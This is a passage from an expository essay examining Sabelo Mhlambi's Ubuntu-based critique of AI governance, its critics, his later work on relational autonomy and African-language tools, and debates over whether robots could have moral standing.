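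The doubt about geography is easier to answer. BU Today called Ubuntu "a pan-African philosophy", a description open to Yilma's question about whether it can represent so diverse a continent. Mhlambi claims only that it is sub-Saharan. Segun, in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, holds that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics in the literature prize communal relations and a dignity grounded in personhood. The literature is by scholars and does not survey what people believe, but it does suggest a family of similar views. As for vagueness, Kamga suggests that Ubuntu may be hard to define because its meaning does not translate easily into English. That may be so, but it does not help an official who has to write a regulation in English.

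An older dispute concerned whether Ubuntu suits modern life. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that South Africa's new black elite was promoting Ubuntu for its own purposes, and that Ubuntu's ideals belonged to small, close-knit communities that have mostly disappeared. Metz replied in *Just the Beginning for Ubuntu* (2014) that scholarly inquiry into Ubuntu as a relational ethic, and its use in politics, were only then properly getting started.

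The charge of elitism has some basis. For example, South Africa's government titled its 2011 white paper on foreign policy "Diplomacy of Ubuntu". But politicians misuse the language of human rights too, and few people conclude that human rights are finished. The objection about small communities is more serious for AI. In a village, people can see who stopped to tie a knot, but a lender and its 100,000 customers are strangers. Mhlambi's recommendations partly address this, since licences and training funds can work between strangers.

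The most systematic answer to the charge of vagueness came in 2025 from Teanna Barrett and colleagues, in *African Data Ethics*. They collected 50 documents from several disciplines and carried out a thematic analysis, a method in which researchers label the ideas in each text and then group the labels into broader themes. They arrived at six principles:

1. Challenge power asymmetries.
2. Assert data self-determination.
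3. Invest in local data institutions and infrastructures.
4. Utilise communalist practices.
5. Center communities on the margins.
6. Uphold the common good.

They then compared the result with seven other data ethics frameworks that represent particular communities. The frameworks covered similar topics, but their interpretations of the shared values differed.

Some of these principles are definite enough to act on. In the Durban case, the second would give borrowers a say over the mobile-money records, and the third would favour a local credit cooperative over a distant lender. But "uphold the common good" is no clearer than "social progress", and none of the six gives a basis for choosing between 17.6% for everyone and separate rates. The framework's method also limits how far it supports Mhlambi's argument. It shows that writers on African data ethics converge on a set of demands, and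 Ubuntu bears most directly on the fourth. The others could come from anyone who objects to how narrowly the benefits of AI are spread. In *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, Barrett (2026) objects that the gains remain concentrated among a few nations.

### Would any decision change?

In the "buzzword" essay that the University of Cape Town republished, Anye Nyamnjoh asks what Ubuntu "is allowed to do" in AI ethics. Nyamnjoh finds it useful in a few places, most clearly on consent. Data about one person often affects others, its value comes from combining many people's records, and its use can deepen inequality, so one person's permission can't justify the whole practice. At the Durban lender, for example, every customer consented, but the system still harmed the people who help their relatives.

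Nyamnjoh's other examples come from Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who treat environmental damage as a break in a relational order that includes ancestors and future generations. This view would support Mhlambi's recommendation on cloud computing better than the five critiques do. They also criticise patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu and point out that mines and electronic waste sites often displace or harm women who farm and care for others. Nyamnjoh finds this reframing deep but "light on procedural detail", and Mhlambi's eight recommendations have the same weakness.

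In discussing consent, Nyamnjoh refers to relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu". Feminist ethics leads to much the same verdict on the lender. So Ubuntu changes the decision if the alternative is to judge by consent and accuracy, but it may change nothing if the alternative is another relational ethics, which is the difficulty Gädeke raised.

*Relational Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending a rule from clinical ethics that would change decisions. Under this rule, someone may breach an ethical principle if doing so will more probably than not enhance communal relationships. Applied to the savings club, it could well permit opening the objecting member's records. The rule is definite, but it also illustrates why people worry about individual rights under Ubuntu.

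On Mhlambi's account, a wrongdoer can become a person again, but has to repair the relationship that the wrong has broken. Data protection law mostly ends with a corrected record, a fine or compensation. South Africa tried something similar to Mhlambi's approach after apartheid. The interim constitution of 1993 spoke of "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation", and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes. Ubuntu, or at least a policy that leaders defended in its name, changed some very important decisions, but it also denied trials to some victims who wanted them. The family of Steve Biko, the activist whom police had killed in 1977, challenged the amnesty law in court and lost.

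For the Durban lender, a version of this might mean telling the refused customers how the score worked, hearing how the refusals had affected them and their relatives, and agreeing with them on how to repair the harm before it could use such records for lending again. A regulator could require this, but none of Mhlambi's eight recommendations proposes such a rule, although it follows more directly from his account of personhood than most of them do.

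## Mhlambi's later work and the paper's influence, 2020 to 2026

In the two years after the paper came out, Mhlambi spoke less about what makes someone a person and more about who funds, owns and profits from AI.

By February 2021 Mhlambi had founded Bantucracy, which BU Today called a technology and technology policy company with a focus on Ubuntu ethics. The chair of a Berkman Klein Center panel that May introduced it as a "public interest organization", according to the transcript, *Foresight and Decolonial Humanitarian Tech Ethics* (2021). The two are usually different, since a company answers to its owners. Neither description includes anything Bantucracy had built or published.

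Mhlambi told BU Today that people should look at who gets venture capital to build AI. He also wanted the skills to spread more widely and the benefits to reach the most underserved. Technology companies belong to the community, he said, so when they must choose between people and profit, "they have to choose people". The 2020 recommendations covered training but not venture capital. The demand that companies choose people is the hardest to meet, because investors can replace a manager who gives up the return they expect. Meeting it would probably take a law or a different form of ownership, and Mhlambi proposed neither in the interview.

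At the May panel he was also more critical of human rights than in his paper, whose subtitle had offered Ubuntu as a human rights framework. He saw "a fundamental flaw" in the existing frameworks because, after decades, they still failed to protect people whose humanity others do not recognise. He wanted to add to them rather than discard them. He also said that some human rights organisations in Africa had ties to American expansion, perhaps even to the CIA. The failures he described may come from a flaw in the idea of human rights, but they could equally come from weak enforcement, in which case stronger courts would help more than a new philosophy.

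### Economic independence and the Manyfesto

Mhlambi gave a seminar on decolonising AI at Stanford in January 2022. According to Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, his case for economic independence drew on Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, and Joshua Nkomo, a leader of Zimbabwe's independence movement. Both men thought political freedom was incomplete without economic freedom. Mhlambi called the present situation corporate neocolonialism, in which foreign companies design AI for their own surroundings, expect it to work everywhere, and take more from a community than they give. He drew on ubuntu when he said that "my worldview is always incomplete", so designers have to consult people who see the world differently. Like the claim in his Toronto abstract, this is a claim about knowledge and does not depend on a theory of persons.

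Two months later, he went further in a Stanford HAI interview, *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022). He said that colonisation "was never about race or domination per se" but was a financial decision, and that racism arose to justify the greed. He described rationality in much the same way, saying it replaced religion as a justification for who should rule and who should own what.

In the 2020 paper, Mhlambi argues that institutions grew out of the definition of a person by reason. In the interview, he puts the wish for profit before the ideas, which is close to the objection that greed caused the harm and philosophy excused it. The later account is easier to defend, but it implies that a new theory of persons would help less, since people who want an excuse can usually find another one.

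In the interview, Mhlambi wrongly said that fingerprinting originated in South Africa as a way to monitor the Black population and eventually led to eugenics. A British official in Bengal began experimenting with the method in 1858, and Francis Galton, who helped make it a science, coined the word "eugenics" before he took up fingerprints. South African governments did later fingerprint Black workers on a huge scale, so the example still supports his broader point that techniques of colonial control can spread.

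Mhlambi also discussed remedies in the interview. He praised Masakhane, a group of African researchers who build language technology for African languages. He asked whether decolonising AI might mean changing a few rules, breaking up corporations or, in an extreme case, Africa cutting off large foreign companies and building its own systems. He did not choose among these options. The last would be very costly for businesses that rely on WhatsApp.

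According to Stanford HAI's article, Mhlambi "and other scholars" drafted the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, a statement that historically marginalised groups should "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". The seminar notice, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Sabelosethu Mhlambi* (2022), also describes it as a collaborative effort, so the text is weak evidence of his personal views. He did endorse its idea that many worlds can exist in one. That idea makes Ubuntu one view among many, a change from the paper, which proposed a single philosophy for governing AI. It leaves open what to do when the views conflict, and a company that runs the same chatbot in a hundred countries still has to choose its default answers.

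### Rebuilding the principle of autonomy

Mhlambi's most developed work since 2020 is an article written with Simona Tiribelli, a moral philosopher at the University of Macerata in Italy. The article is about respect for human autonomy, a principle that most AI guidelines share. The European Commission's expert group, for example, listed it first among the four principles in its 2019 guidelines.

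Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, argue that the principle of autonomy in AI ethics guidelines is flawed because it reduces autonomy to rational self-determination. On this view, people are autonomous if they can reflect on their reasons and choose among their options. Designers can then respect autonomy by giving users information, asking for consent and letting them withdraw it. Mhlambi and Tiribelli think this view misses many violations of autonomy, especially harms tied to the legacy of colonisation that fall mostly on people who are already marginalised.

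Tiribelli explains the reason most clearly in a solo essay, *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*. Oppression may already have shaped both people's options and the judgement they use to choose between them. A choice can then look autonomous while it merely rationalises the oppression.

From the mid-2010s, Facebook's Free Basics let people in dozens of mostly poor countries open a selection of websites without paying for data, on technical conditions that Facebook set. Someone who understood this and signed up made a rational, fully informed choice, but she had no say in the conditions and perhaps no affordable way to reach the rest of the internet. Free Basics would satisfy a guideline that required only her consent. Mhlambi and Tiribelli would also ask why those were her options, and the answer would include a long history of underinvestment and foreign ownership.

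Some liberals would ask the same question. The liberal philosopher Joseph Raz held in 1986 that nobody is autonomous without an adequate range of options. The criticism therefore applies more to the guidelines, which reduce a philosophical idea to a consent form, than to liberal philosophy. The article's abstract partly allows for this by criticising the principle "as currently formalized".

To rebuild the principle of autonomy, Mhlambi and Tiribelli use relational autonomy, the view that a person's self-direction depends on social relations and can be damaged by them. They draw on moral philosophy as well as Ubuntu. Feminist and communitarian philosophers developed much of that moral philosophy, and *Beyond individualism*, an article on medical ethics, stresses that they were criticizing the idea of the isolated individual, not autonomy itself. Philosophers usually distinguish two versions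 of relational autonomy. In the weaker one, good relationships help people develop the ability to run their own lives, which few Kantians would deny. In the stronger one, standing in the right relations is part of what autonomy is, so a person whom others dominate lacks some autonomy however well she reasons. Tiribelli's essay names solidarity as the condition that Ubuntu adds.

The article is a more modest project than the 2020 paper. Mhlambi now has to persuade a regulator only that a principle already in its guidelines is too narrow, not that Kant was wrong about persons. The article also avoids calling anyone "not a person". It applies Ubuntu to autonomy, consent and privacy, where Ubuntu makes a substantive contribution according to the essay on the University of Cape Town website. But because the article also relies on feminist ethics, it does little to show that Ubuntu in particular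 is needed.

### What the new principle would change

The 2023 article's clearest practical aim is for relational AI to give users and their community "more say and power over their online experiences", a line Warmhold Mollema quotes in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*. The 2020 paper had already recommended this for users, and the article extends it to their community.

Tiribelli's essay is more specific about bias. She opposes parity models, which aim to make a system perform equally well, or give equal outputs, for all the groups it covers. In her view, they correct the system's results without addressing the inequality behind them. She would use AI to find out why a bias arises, which relations of power it reflects and who keeps it going.

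One of her examples, an algorithm that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, supports her. It used past medical spending as a proxy for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a parity test of its predictions. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

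Asking why the bias arose was therefore essential. But Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score, which is also a test of parity, and the repair was to predict illness instead of cost. Neither step required a relational theory of autonomy. The theory is more useful for explaining why Black patients received less care in the first place, which no change to the algorithm will fix.

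Relational autonomy also carries a danger, raised in an essay in The Philosopher, that if oppression takes away autonomy, people will conclude that poor women are bad judges of what should happen to them. James Humphries, a political theorist at the University of Glasgow, replies that relational accounts oppose the power relations that paternalism needs. He accepts that many people lack autonomy, and calls this "a problem for the world rather than the theory".

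The danger seems real, but it depends on how officials use the principle. India's telecoms regulator barred pricing schemes like Free Basics in 2016. A regulator can defend such a ban on the grounds that one company shouldn't control what poor people can reach. It could also argue that poor users don't know their own interests, which insults those users, who may lose the only internet they have. Tiribelli's point about restricted options supports the first defence. Her point about tainted judgement could support the second, so the principle would be safer if it applied mainly to options and to those who set them. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* lists relational autonomy alongside autonomy as agency and autonomy as authenticity. A guideline that kept all three would still give weight to what users say they want.

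Mollema objects instead to Mhlambi and Tiribelli's claim that experiences of colonisation vary too much for any single framework to address its effects. He argues that local efforts have common traits, that AI and capitalism are global, and that isolated attempts to decolonise AI will fail as some independence movements did. He may be right that cooperation is needed, but countries can cooperate on competition law, for example, without agreeing on one theory of decolonisation.

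Tiribelli has since taken the pluralist side further without Mhlambi. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) returns to personhood and considers Ubuntu alongside the ethics of the Mapuche of South America and the Māori of New Zealand. She proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach that uses Indigenous and Western knowledge together. Mhlambi wanted in 2020 to move from rationality to relationality, whereas Two-Eyed Seeing retains Western knowledge.

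### Keyboards, companies and Congress

Mhlambi's most practical project after 2020 concerned African languages. He described it at an online event in March 2022, and Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues published an edited transcript as *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (2023). He said that nineteenth-century missionaries gave southern African languages a Latin alphabet to print bibles cheaply. He also said that a Xhosa paragraph still takes more than twice as long to read as an English one, and blamed the script. The related Sotho languages use the same letters but write several short words where Xhosa and Zulu write one long one, so spelling conventions may matter more than the alphabet.

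Mhlambi saw the same loss of control in software. Google Translate turned the Zulu phrase *umuntu wabantu*, "a person of the people", into "a man of the people", although *umuntu* has no gender. Zulu lacked even good spelling correction, so his team had made a phone keyboard with word prediction, spelling correction and what he called the largest collection of African GIFs. Thousands of people were using it. The keyboard is a small product, but it gives people something they can use without waiting for a foreign company. None of the paper's eight recommendations does this directly.

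Mhlambi also warned that the more companies learn about African languages, the better they can watch the people who speak them. The warning also applies to his own product, since a keyboard handles everything its user types. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer at the same event, said that African languages have their own histories of power, and that many Ethiopians regard Amharic as an imperial language. Her point bears on Ubuntu too, because a tool that serves "the community" in one language can exclude some of its members.

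Stanford HAI's seminar notice lists Mhlambi as the founder of Bhala, an African-language company whose name is Zulu for "write". The keyboard would fit such a company. According to his TechCongress biography, he most recently founded an AI startup, backed by the investor Techstars in 2022, to widen access to financial technology in emerging markets. The biography does not name the startup, so it may or may not be Bhala.

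In 2025 Mhlambi joined the minority staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, where he worked for the subcommittees on intellectual property and antitrust, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2025). TechCongress places technologists in Congress as policy advisers. Its biography of Mhlambi describes his focus as the benefits of large language models and their risks, including algorithmic bias and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and does not mention Ubuntu.

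### What other writers took from the paper

Within three months of the paper's publication, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute included a summary of it in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, and Birhane cited it the following year. Many later writers give it only a sentence. *Understanding AI and power*, for instance, credits Mhlambi with an account of personhood based on community and shared humanity rather than individual autonomy. Steen goes further and uses Mhlambi's five critiques of automated decisions.

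The 2023 article may have reached more scholars than its topic would suggest. The University of Macerata's repository records 54 Scopus citations, from works on quite different subjects. They include *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) and *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), which is about African concepts of trust. These citations show that the writers knew of the article, but don't establish that it changed their views.

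The 2020 paper had little influence on *The Ubuntu Robot* by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2022). He cites it once, as a proposal for a more relational framework for governing AI, to show that work on Ubuntu and technology exists but gets little attention. His main argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them within a shared way of life. Coeckelbergh thinks the same is true of robots.

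He writes that a Western companion robot serves a lonely individual, whereas an Ubuntu robot, though its hardware might be identical, would belong to a group, have a social role in it and take its goals from the community. He also thinks the West needs such ideas more than Africa does, because it has more individualism to correct. But if the robot takes its goals from the group, a widow who wants to keep her health private from her family could lose that privacy, as could the savings club member who wants her records closed.

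### Could a machine become a person?

Coeckelbergh's robot belongs to the group without necessarily being a person. In 2022 Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atiure and Martin Ajei went further and used Ubuntu to argue that a social robot could have moral standing, meaning that people would owe it something for its own sake. They tested the idea on robots from two novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, cares for a sick girl and gives up some of her own fluid in the hope of saving her. On their account, Klara's relationships and concern for others earn her moral standing. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, has a weaker claim to it because he reasons brilliantly but relates to people badly.

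A test based on reason might rank the two robots in the opposite order. Replacing rational with relational personhood could therefore change which machines count as persons, as well as how people treat one another. The comparison also answers the question Menkiti left open, whether a person has to be human.

But Klara narrates Ishiguro's novel, so readers know that she cares. Nobody has that access to a real chatbot, and a company can train one to sound caring so that it keeps its customers. If relations are the test, someone has to decide whether they must be mutual or only feel mutual to the human. Menkiti's emphasis on obligations suggests that they must be mutual. A warm manner would then not be enough, because a machine would need obligations to others and have to answer for failing to meet them.

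Tollon and Naidoo (2021), in *On and beyond artifacts in moral relations*, examine Coeckelbergh's earlier account of how people come to owe moral concern to machines. They agree that moral concern shouldn't depend on a thing's inner properties, but they argue that his account leads to relativism and neglects the role of power in social relations. Slaveholders, for example, were in a relationship with the people they enslaved, and the slaveholders decided who counted morally. A technology company could similarly encourage its customers to treat a product as a friend, and then claim protection for the product.

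We can take relations with machines seriously without settling these questions. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, include relations with machines among those that matter to a person's autonomy. An app that isolates a teenager from her friends can damage her autonomy whether or not the app is a person. This conclusion is more useful for governing present systems than deciding whether Klara is a person.

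### Ubuntu in African policy

The paper's documented influence is on scholars. The word *Ubuntu* in an official text would not be enough to show that the paper influenced governments. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and South Africa published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month. Officials in both places had older or more readily available sources for Ubuntu than a Harvard discussion paper, such as South Africa's interim constitution and the African Commission's resolution on AI. Convincing evidence of Mhlambi's influence would be a citation, an account by someone who drafted the text, or a proposal as distinctive as his revocable licences for community data.
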